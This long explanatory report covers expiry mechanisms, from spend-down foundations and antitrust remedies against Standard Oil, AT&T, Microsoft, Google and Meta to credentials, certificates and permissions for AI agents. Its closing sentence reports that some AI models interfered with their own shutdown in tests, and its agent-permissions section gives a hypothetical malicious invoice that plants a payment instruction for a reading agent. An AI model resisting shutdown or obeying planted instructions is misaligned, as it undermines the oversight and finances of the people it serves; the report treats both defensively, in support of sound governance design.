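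Rosenwald died in 1932, and his fund closed in 1948, nine years before its deadline. By then it had committed about $22.5 million, including more than $10 million for the education of Black Americans, as JTA (1948) reported. It could have done more with better investments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts that the fund held only Sears shares, which fell from $190 to $10 between 1929 and 1932.

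The Gates Foundation, which funds work on global health and poverty, is the largest foundation planning to close. In *My new deadline*, published in May 2025, Bill Gates announced that it would close on 31 December 2045, after spending more than $200 billion. Its first charter would have let it continue for several decades after its founders' deaths. Gates wrote that too many urgent problems needed the money now, and that a firm date would give the foundation's partners more certainty. AP (2025) put the endowment at $77 billion and the fortune Gates was promising at $107 billion. The plan averages $10 billion in spending a year, while the legal minimum for the existing endowment would be about $3.9 billion.

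The Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026) confirmed that the foundation will close in 2045. Donor governments were already cutting tens of billions of dollars in aid when Gates announced the closure, which will make the exit harder. Gates admits that no foundation can replace that money. Programs that depend on the foundation have until 2045 to find other funders.

### The case for perpetual endowments

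Hospitals and museums have continuing expenses, and an endowment makes them less dependent on current donors and politicians. A lasting foundation can also build up expertise that would scatter if it closed. Russell Sage Foundation's *Operating Principles of the Larger Foundations* described foundations as the only givers able to spend all their time learning how to give well.

A long-lived foundation can also take on problems its donor never considered. The Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913, helped set up the International Rice Research Institute in 1960, whose new rice varieties greatly increased harvests in Asia. A 40-year limit would have closed the foundation in 1953. Rosenwald was right that donors cannot predict future needs, but that is a stronger argument against narrow instructions than against lasting funds, since trustees with broad powers can change course.

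Whether to spend down depends on how much more good the money does now than later. At a 5% return, $1 million can pay $50,000 a year forever or about $80,000 a year for 20 years. Spending down adds about $30,000 a year for two decades but gives up $50,000 a year after that. Early spending is likely to be better if it helps eradicate a disease, because every later generation benefits. The case for it is weaker for a scholarship fund, since students will need help in 2060 too.

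University officials have often presented keeping endowments forever and spending only their earnings as a duty. Trollinger challenges this with historical cases of donors who limited how long their gifts would last. A Capital Research Center study (1998) recommends closing foundations within 25 years of the donor's death, but would leave the decision to donors rather than the state. Leaving it to donors is reasonable as long as the law also requires a minimum payout, because other taxpayers bear part of the cost of the tax exemption. Donors who want a foundation to close should make the closing date a condition of the gift, as Rosenwald did, because trustees and staff who decide later will have their own jobs at stake.

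## Breaking up or restraining dominant firms

A dominant company can hold its position for decades. Antitrust law lets a government ask a court to restrain such a company or break it up, but it sets no expiry date as a sunset clause does. The company continues as it is unless a government sues, wins and defends the result on appeal, so delay helps the company.

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unlawful means, but being large is not itself an offense. The government must define a market and prove that the company can control prices or shut out rivals in it. It must also prove that the company gained or kept this power by excluding rivals, not just by offering a better product. This resembles the distinction between entrenchment and deserved survival, but judges examine the company's conduct, not whether customers would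 choose it if they were starting fresh. For example, the owner of a messaging service may have done nothing illegal even if people stay only because their friends use it.

### What a court can order

A break-up splits a company into separately owned parts. Its main advantage is that it changes motives. A telephone company that no longer owns an equipment factory has no reason to refuse better equipment from someone else, so nobody has to supervise its purchases. But a break-up is disruptive and hard to reverse, and it may destroy efficiencies. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer write in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that there is little evidence on the effects of break-ups. They would support one only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper remedy can achieve them.

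Conduct rules forbid particular practices, such as contracts that stop a customer from dealing with rivals. They can target the offense precisely, and a court can relax them if they do harm. Their weakness is that the company still wants to exclude its rivals and knows its business better than its supervisors do.

Courts can also make a company license its patents or share its data. This helps when rivals lack something they can't reasonably create themselves, but it does little for rivals that can't reach customers. Companies may also invest less in developing things they expect to have to share.

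Blocking a merger is the least disruptive remedy because the two businesses are still separate. But it is difficult, because officials have to predict which small company would become a serious competitor if left independent.

### Standard Oil

Around 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. The federal government sued the company in November 1906, accusing it of obtaining secret discounts from railroads and cutting prices locally to ruin rivals. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company. The parent company had six months to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders.

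The order created separate companies but did not immediately create competition. Each shareholder received a stake in every subsidiary, so Rockefeller remained the largest owner of companies that were supposed to compete. Many also kept their old territories and moved into one another's markets only gradually. One sold oil in New York and New England, for example, and another on the Pacific coast.

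Independence let managers try things that headquarters had refused. In *The Prize*, the historian Daniel Yergin recounts that William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, had asked for $1 million to build equipment that would get more gasoline from each barrel of oil, but headquarters turned him down. After the break-up, the Indiana company's board approved the project, and it was a great success. The example shows how splitting a company can give a rejected idea another chance, though it cannot show that the break-up increased innovation overall.

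Some of Standard Oil's successors later recombined. The New Jersey and New York companies became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. BP bought the Ohio and Indiana companies. By then the oil industry was far larger and had many other big producers, so none of these mergers came close to restoring Standard's old market share.

### AT&T and the two remedies

AT&T's history is a better test, because the government tried patent licensing first and a break-up later. In the 1940s AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephone service. The system's local companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the equipment market.

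The government sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Defense Department lobbied against this because it considered AT&T's Bell System vital to national defense. In January 1956 the two sides settled with a consent decree, a court order on agreed terms, which left the company intact. AT&T had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

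To estimate how much other inventors built on Bell's patents, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited them. They compared this with citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. Over the first five years, citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, but those by large, old companies rose by only about 6%.

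The number of new patents also rose, by 25% in fields where Bell had to license its patents compared with similar fields where it did not. This makes it more likely that the decree increased innovation, and didn't just lead inventors to cite Bell's patents more freely once nobody could charge them for using the ideas. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, because it led Bell to license the transistor widely.

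Yet the decree did not achieve its purpose. The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, where the study found no increase in follow-on innovation. The published version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), confirms that the lasting gain came only in other industries. Bell's local companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so rivals who could use Bell's patents for free had almost nobody to sell to.

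The government sued AT&T again in November 1974. The company agreed to a break-up in January 1982, and it took effect on 1 January 1984. The local telephone companies became seven independent regional firms, while AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and its research laboratories. The regional firms now had no reason to favor Western Electric.

This time innovation in telecommunications did increase. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that US inventors' telecommunications patenting rose by 19%, driven by companies outside the old Bell System, and that inventions became more diverse. Bell's successors patented less than before but produced as many top inventions, which eases the fear that a break-up would ruin a great laboratory. However, digital switching, fiber optics and personal computers were spreading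 in the same years, and their effects are hard to separate completely from those of the break-up.

Free use of Bell's patents helped inventors in industries where Bell did not control the customers, and telephone equipment improved faster after the break-up gave equipment makers new customers. A court that orders a company to share technology or data should therefore also check whether rivals can reach customers.

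Most of the telephone companies later recombined too. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven regional firms, bought three of the others between 1997 and 2006. In 2005 it also bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. Two more of the seven merged to form the core of Verizon. Regulators allowed these mergers partly because cable and mobile companies had begun to compete for telephone customers. Keeping companies apart after a court-ordered break-up therefore depends on later decisions about mergers. The equipment business stayed separate, which was the part of the break-up that mattered most for equipment makers.

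### Microsoft and the cost of delay

Antitrust cases take years even when the government wins.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Break-up, December 1911 | 5 years |
| AT&T, first case | January 1949 | Patent licensing and limits on its business, January 1956 | 7 years |
| AT&T, second case | November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years |
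| Microsoft | May 1998 | Conduct rules, November 2002 | 4½ years |
| Google search | October 2020 | Conduct rules and data sharing, February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Meta | December 2020 | None; Meta won in November 2025 | None |

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, accusing it of using its control of Windows to stop computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape, a rival web browser. A judge ruled against Microsoft in April 2000 and two months later ordered it to split in two. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding but threw out the break-up, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters about the case. The government then agreed to a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct instead, which a new judge approved in November 2002.

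By then Netscape had lost to Microsoft, whose browser had more than 90% of users. AOL had bought Netscape in 1999. The rules could protect later competitors but came too late to revive Netscape, whose treatment had prompted the lawsuit. They were due to last five years, but the court extended parts of them until May 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce the technical documents other companies needed to make their software work with Windows.

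Some people credit the case with protecting Google, then a young company, since Microsoft might otherwise have used Windows to steer people to its own search engine. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

### Google search

The Justice Department brought a similar case against Google on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. He issued his decision on remedies on 2 September 2025 and the final order on 5 December. The order took effect 60 days later.

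The case centered on default search engines, the ones already set up on a new phone or browser. Few people change them. Google paid Apple, phone makers and others $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the exclusive default, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The contracts covered about half of all US searches.

These payments produced a self-reinforcing advantage. Default status brought Google more searches, which gave it more data about what people wanted. It used the data to improve its results, which attracted more users and advertisers, and it spent some of the extra revenue on the next round of contracts. Rivals without those searches could not collect enough data to catch up. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when its closest rival, Microsoft's Bing, had 6%.

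Google argues that it won fairly because Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience, MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. Mehta accepted that a company may win customers with a better product. But he found that the contracts had also kept rivals from improving theirs, so Google's quality was partly a result of the exclusion.

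The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bans Google from making exclusive contracts and limits its default agreements to one year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and offer them five-year licenses to show its search results while they build their own systems. A competitor can use these results for at most 40% of its US searches in the first year, and the limit then falls so that competitors do not depend on Google permanently. The order also covers Google's AI products, to stop it from buying the same exclusive position for them.

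Mehta refused to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that he said the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He also applied a rule from the Microsoft litigation that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance but were not its only cause. Under this rule, break-ups will be rare when a company has both a good product and unlawful contracts, because nobody can show how large the company would have been without the contracts.

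He also let Google keep paying for default status, provided the contracts are not exclusive. A ban might have hurt companies that rely on the money, such as browser makers, and perhaps their customers. But a one-year limit may change little if Google can outbid everyone each year. Suppose Google earns 10 cents from a search and a rival earns 6 cents. Even if the rival offers Apple all 6 cents, Google can offer 7 and keep 3. Renewal could then become a formality, as it did with Tennessee's bulk renewals of expiring rules. Mehta thought well-funded AI companies might now be able to compete for these contracts, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

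Both sides appealed. Google filed first, in January 2026, and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department wants only the ban on payments and has not challenged the refusal to order a sale of Chrome. It argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a ban before considering the harm to Google's partners. In their brief, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that without a ban Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

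The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the Justice Department filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides had asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They have also been arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's claim that the government's proposals go beyond what Mehta intended.

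### Meta and a market that changed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust with the Justice Department, sued Facebook in December 2020. The company, now called Meta, had bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC said Facebook had bought them to eliminate future rivals, and wanted a court to make the company sell them.

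The FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the 2025 trial. It defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. This left out TikTok and YouTube, which mostly show videos by strangers. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that both belonged in the market and that Meta had no monopoly once he counted them. Meta's own apps had also moved toward videos by strangers. Friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, the company says in an appeal filing quoted by MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

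The ruling does not show that the purchases were harmless. If Meta had a monopoly in 2015, it may have harmed users and advertisers for years before TikTok arrived. No one can know whether an independent Instagram would have challenged Facebook sooner. But an order to sell would have taken effect in the 2026 market, so the judge had reason to ask whether Meta was still dominant.

The FTC could have acted earlier and much more easily. In 2012 it reviewed Facebook's agreement to buy Instagram for about $1 billion and let the purchase proceed. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, so its importance was far from obvious. A regulator that blocked every purchase like this would stop many harmless ones and make it harder for founders to sell their companies. A more limited approach is to investigate more closely when a dominant company pays an unusually high price for a small one, as Facebook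 did.

In October 2026 the FTC asked an appeals court to reinstate its antitrust case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The government also failed to break up Google's advertising technology business; a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open its systems to competitors instead. The two agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

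### The claim that competition is enough

Critics of antitrust say that competition removes dominant companies anyway, often before the courts can act. Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about 64% by 1911, as new companies grew up around the Texas oil fields. The government sued the computer maker IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, and the personal computer soon weakened IBM more than the lawsuit had. TikTok likewise weakened Meta's hold on social media. Judge Mehta expected AI to do more to weaken Google's monopoly than any court order could, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Judge orders search shake-up in subdued Google monopoly case ruling* (2025).

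But Google's share of searches grew over the decade before the lawsuit, and investors regarded search as a "no fly zone" because new companies could not reach users. Western Electric kept its hold on telephone equipment for decades, even after rivals could use its patents for free. In both cases the dominant company controlled access to customers. By contrast, TikTok could reach people through app stores that Meta did not own, and makers of personal computers could sell them in ordinary shops. New technology seems most likely to displace a dominant company when newcomers can reach buyers without permission from that company or its business partners.

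On this view, AI companies can challenge Google only if they can get onto phones and browsers. The Justice Department fears that Google, itself a leading AI developer, will use its search profits to keep them off. Extending the ban on exclusive contracts to AI products may therefore matter more than the data sharing. Mehta's confidence in AI is also not an argument against antitrust, since his own order helps keep the market open.

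The chance that a new technology might soon overtake a dominant company is a better reason to avoid breaking it up than to avoid enforcement altogether. A court can ban the company's exclusive contracts with little disruption, and can lift the ban if the threat to competition disappears. Splitting the company could take years, and by then the original problem may no longer exist.

### Decrees that never ended

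Antitrust orders can also outlast their purpose. In 2018 the Justice Department found that nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments, some dating back more than a century, had no end date. Like obsolete agencies, they continued by default, because someone had to ask a court to end each one. Many of the companies no longer existed, and others may have thought it cheaper to ignore an outdated rule than to hire lawyers to remove it. The Supreme Court had also made such requests hard to win. In 1932 it refused to relax a decree that kept large meatpackers out of the grocery business, saying that only a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions would justify a change.

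Perpetual rules can do harm when technology changes. The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business for a quarter of a century, while computers and telephone networks were becoming part of the same industry. AT&T escaped this restriction only by agreeing to the break-up.

Since 1979, the Justice Department has limited new decrees to a set term, usually ten years, but the limit did not apply to older decrees. In 2018 it began asking courts to end those, after inviting the public to object. The best known were the Paramount decrees, which followed a 1938 lawsuit against the major Hollywood studios. They had separated the largest studios from their theaters and banned block booking, in which a theater must take a group of films to get the one it wants. The Justice Department argued that the old studio system was gone and that viewers now had television and streaming. Some independent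 theaters objected because they feared studios would again force unwanted films on them. A judge ended the decrees in August 2020 but kept the ban on block booking for two more years so that theaters could adjust.

After a review, the Justice Department decided in January 2021 to keep two other old decrees, both from 1941. They govern ASCAP and BMI, which license music on behalf of songwriters and publishers. Radio stations, bars and restaurants rely on the decrees for access to millions of songs at prices they can challenge in court. The decrees' age was no reason to end them, since the two organizations still control the rights to most popular music.

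A fixed term avoids the need to hunt for forgotten decrees, but a company may be able to wait it out. The Google order deals with this by letting the court extend its six-year term, which ends in February 2032. For four years after the order expires, the government can also ask the court for at least four more years if it has evidence that Google broke the rules while they were in force. The order can end early if Google and the government agree that it is no longer needed to protect competition.

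However, the six years began when the order took effect, not when Google complied with it. The government must report when Google has substantially complied, but that date does not affect when the order expires. Unless the court grants an extension, each month that Google and the government spend arguing over how to share the data leaves competitors one month less to use it. A drafter can remove this incentive to delay by starting each obligation's term on the day the company first fulfills it.

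## Putting expiry dates on automated systems and AI agents

An automated system, like an old antitrust decree, continues until somebody ends it. People build their work around it, and the staff who understood it move to other jobs. AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human direction, are riskier to leave running because they can hold passwords, spend money and give work to other agents. An expiry date can help, but its designer first has to decide what should expire.

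### Four things that can expire

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent depends on four things, and ending one does not end the others. The first is permission to use the system, which comes from a regulator or the company's own managers. The second is the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital tokens that the company's bank accepts. The third is the delegation behind those credentials, the finance manager's decision to let the agent act on her behalf. The fourth is the model, the trained AI system that works out what to do, which usually belongs to another company.

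| What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the system | The software runs and its credentials work until someone switches them off |
| The credentials | The manager's delegation still stands, so the agent can obtain new ones |
| The delegation | Existing tokens may work until they expire |
| The model | The company can connect the agent to another model and keep the same credentials |

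Deleting an agent's software may be the least effective step in shutting it down, because anyone who copied its password can still use its account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends listing every agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent loses its access, but its records remain for anyone who later needs to find out what it did.

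### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets expiry dates for some permissions. It treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as biometric identification, hiring and welfare. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. In some cases a notified body, an assessor that a government has approved, must examine the system and issue a certificate.

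The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, after which it expires by default. The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but the notified body must reassess the system first. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time.

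Most systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act will never need a certificate, so they have none that could expire. Article 43 requires a notified body to assess only some biometric systems, and providers that fully apply official technical standards can assess even those themselves. Providers of all other Annex III systems, including those for hiring and welfare, assess their own. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but otherwise a system can run indefinitely on its first one, even if the people it is used to evaluate have changed.

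The number of certificates may shrink further. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by October 2026. Until the others appear, providers of biometric systems have to use a notified body. After that, many of them will be able to assess themselves instead and avoid an expiry date. The Commission can require notified bodies for other Annex III uses. This power lasts five years at a time but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

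A provider that needs a certificate can usually choose which notified body to hire, so these bodies have a commercial reason to be lenient. The Act removes this choice for biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities and has a public regulator assess them instead.

None of these requirements apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A four-year certificate issued in December 2027 could run until December 2031, so it will be years before anyone knows how strict renewals are. Systems already in use when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Like the Clean Air Act's exemption for old coal plants, this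 gives owners a reason to keep an old system instead of replacing it.

### What a renewal date might have caught in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can keep running an unlawful automated system. The scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns them $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they seem to have earned $13,000 while claiming benefits. The government would then demand money they did not owe.

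People inside and outside the government raised doubts for years. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, lawyers advised the social services department in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry in early 2017. In 2018 the head of the department running the scheme raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, according to the national anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026).

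The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Canberra Times reports that their settlement with the government was worth $1.2 billion.

We can only infer what an expiry date would have changed. Suppose the government had authorized the scheme for two years from July 2015 and required an independent review before renewing it. The review would have taken place in the first half of 2017, when there were already many complaints. A reviewer who asked for the scheme's legal basis might have found the 2014 advice, or learned that the department had no good answer. If the scheme had then lapsed, it would have ended more than two years earlier than it did.

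But the Ombudsman, an independent official, examined the scheme in 2017, and it continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists the Ombudsman among the checks that "did not or could not" stop it. The commission found that the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting outside legal advice, or at least formally recommended that the department get some. The commission's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation, so officials who misled one reviewer might have misled others too.

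A deadline would therefore have helped only if the reviewer could demand every piece of legal advice and hire independent lawyers. Even then, ministers who wanted the savings might have renewed the scheme. But with an expiry date, the scheme could have stopped by default while the question of its legality remained unanswered, instead of continuing as it did in 2017.

The AI Act's certificates would probably not have covered a European Robodebt. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but providers assess these systems themselves. Simple averaging may not count as AI at all. To cover such schemes, a drafter should put the expiry date on an agency's power to make automated decisions, whatever the technology. Independent MP Kate Chaney's bill, introduced in September 2026, is similarly broad but uses different safeguards. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making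 (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that agencies would have to assess the risks of significant automated decisions and explain them to the people affected.

### How time-to-live works

Credentials can expire much faster than certificates. A token with a time-to-live stops working after a set period, often minutes or hours, unless a system reissues it, whereas an ordinary password works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it.

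The rules become more complicated when agents pass work to one another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which every permission names a resource, an operation, any conditions and a time-to-live. An agent can give another agent only permissions it holds itself, and they cannot outlast its own.

Suppose the finance manager gives a planning agent an hour to handle some invoices. The planning agent asks a matching agent to compare the invoices with orders, and the matching agent asks a reading agent to extract the amounts.

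| Agent | Receives permission at | May do | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 9:00 | Read invoices, draft payments, send payments | 10:00 |
| Matching agent | 9:20 | Read invoices, draft payments | 9:50 |
| Reading agent | 9:40 | Read invoices | 9:50 |

Before each action, the system removes the expired permissions of every agent in the chain. It allows the action only if all of them still hold the permission that the action needs. It then checks the conditions, such as a limit on the size of a payment, and what the agents have already done in that session. Finally, it records the decision.

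At 9:45 the reading agent can open an invoice, because all three agents have permission to read invoices. If a malicious invoice contains an instruction to send a payment and the reading agent tries to follow it, the system blocks the payment, because only the planning agent may send one. By 9:51 the reading and matching agents can no longer act, but the planning agent can work until 10:00.

A designer has to compare when permissions end, not just how long they last. Suppose the matching agent had given the reading agent 25 minutes. That is shorter than the matching agent's own 30 minutes, but it would run until 10:05, after every other permission in the chain had expired. Tallam states the rule in terms of duration, which would allow this. The check before each action would still catch the problem, since the matching agent's permission has expired by 9:51, but comparing end times prevents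 the faulty permission from being granted.

Tallam built the part of the system that makes these decisions. In trials, it applied the limits correctly every time and took a few millionths of a second per decision, so frequent checks need not slow agents down. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

Every permission in Tallam's design must have an end date, so for jobs that last months, a controlling program reissues short permissions at intervals and logs each renewal. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe a two-level version in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent, its schedule, the most it may do and a final expiry date. The agent also needs a short-lived permission for each run, which the system issues at the start of the run after fetching the owner's latest rules. If the owner tightens the rules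 on Monday, Tuesday's run follows the new rules without anyone reauthorizing the agent. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

When a person approves a 90-day standing delegation for an agent that runs once a day, the system renews the agent's permission 90 times based on that one decision. The automatic renewals limit how long a thief could use a stolen token and let the owner cancel the job between runs, but no one checks during those 90 days whether the job is still worth doing.

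Website security certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the right site, already have expiry dates. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues them for free, has made them last 90 days since 2015, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal. In 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of any such certificate to 47 days by 2029. Renewal confirms only that the applicant still controls the site's address, so automated renewal can keep an abandoned website's certificate valid for years.

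A valid token also does not prove that whoever issued it had the right to do so. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical systems can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. If the finance manager leaves the company, her agent's tokens may keep renewing even though she can no longer delegate anything. A company can prevent this by ending all of a person's delegations when they leave their post, but if an agent's principal is a person who has died or a company that has dissolved, there may be nobody to notice.

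### Permissions that expire too late or too early

If the planning agent sends its last payment at 9:15, it can still spend money for another 45 minutes. During that time, a mistake or a malicious message could lead it to make an unwanted payment. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying permission to the task as well as to a time limit, as drafters can do with emergency powers. A leaked password, unusual activity or a change of model should also end a permission early.

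An agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000 before a one-hour permission expires, so a designer should also limit the number and total value of its actions.

A permission can also expire in the middle of a job, after the agent has taken money out of one account but before paying it into another. Tallam proposes pairing each action with one that reverses it, an idea borrowed from older business software. Permission to take the first action then includes permission to undo it later. This works for a bank transfer between a company's own accounts, but not for an email that someone has already read. Tallam would require explicit authorization for actions that nobody can reverse.

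An agent can avoid some of these failures by checking before it starts that it has enough time to finish. The system can also allow a short grace period in which the agent may finish or undo work but not begin anything new.

### Reviewers who approve everything

Short-lived permissions fail differently when a person has to approve each renewal. Surapani and colleagues argue that people who receive too many requests approve them mechanically or tell the system to remember their approval. They infer this and did not measure it, but legislatures have similarly renewed hundreds of rules in one vote.

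If a company has 200 agents and a manager must renew each one daily, spending two minutes on each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If each renewal lasts 30 days, about seven come up daily, and the manager can spend an hour on each in about the same total time. Human renewals can therefore be stricter when they last longer, provided that the agents' underlying tokens still expire quickly.

Companies can also reserve human attention for the actions that need it. Surapani and colleagues would let agents do low-risk reading with narrow, logged permissions, have the receiving service check medium-risk actions automatically, and require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The request should show exactly what action the agent proposes, which data it would use, and what information led to the proposal. The person should be able to accept it, refuse it or approve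 a narrower version.

An August 2026 opinion article in Cyber Daily, *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, proposes giving each agent an "authority lease". The lease would name a human owner and state the agent's purpose, what it can access, when the lease ends and what evidence renewal requires. Before renewing a 30-day lease, the owner would have to explain whether the job still needs doing, which permissions the agent could lose, when people had to step in and how much harm a mistake could cause.

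The article reports no trial of the idea, but it suggests a useful measure, the number of permissions that owners remove at renewal. If owners remove none in a year of renewals, either the permissions were right from the start or nobody is reading the requests. A company can find out which by adding an obviously unnecessary permission to a few requests and seeing whether anyone objects.

The owner of an agent usually benefits from keeping it, so a lease of this kind still relies on self-assessment. For agents that could do serious damage, someone outside the owner's team should decide whether to renew the lease, and should have staff to examine the agent independently, as the Texas sunset commission does.

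### Retiring a model

AI developers regularly withdraw old models. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also published the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. OpenAI lists a shutdown date for each model it plans to withdraw from its service for software developers, usually with a suggested replacement. After that date, requests to the old model fail.

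A retirement date resembles a term limit because it removes a model even if some users would choose it again. But Anthropic's dates set a minimum time that a model will remain available, rather than a maximum as a term limit does. The developer itself also chooses the date, often to free up computing capacity, and can change its mind.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some of them because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm style. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Like Social Security and the mortgage deduction, GPT-4o had gained beneficiaries who defended it.

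On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which probably meant several hundred thousand people. Most users had already moved to newer models, so those who wanted to keep GPT-4o had much less influence. Their attachment to the model also did not necessarily mean that it served them well, since lawsuits filed in 2025 alleged that it had encouraged delusions and suicide in some users.

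After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, software developers could still use it through a separate OpenAI service. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, which the developer cannot retire.

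Retiring a model, like limiting a president's terms, leaves the powers of the office unchanged. A company can switch its payment agent to a new model overnight, and the new model gets the old one's passwords and spending limits. Because the new model may be more capable or make different mistakes, the company should decide again what the agent may do whenever it changes the model.

### What software makes easier and harder

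Software can enforce an expiry date more precisely than a constitution can. A president near the end of a term can try to extend it by appointing friendly judges or calling a referendum, but an access token that expires at 9:50 stops working at 9:50, provided the service that receives it checks the expiry time. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the mechanism that enforces an expiry date must be outside the agent.

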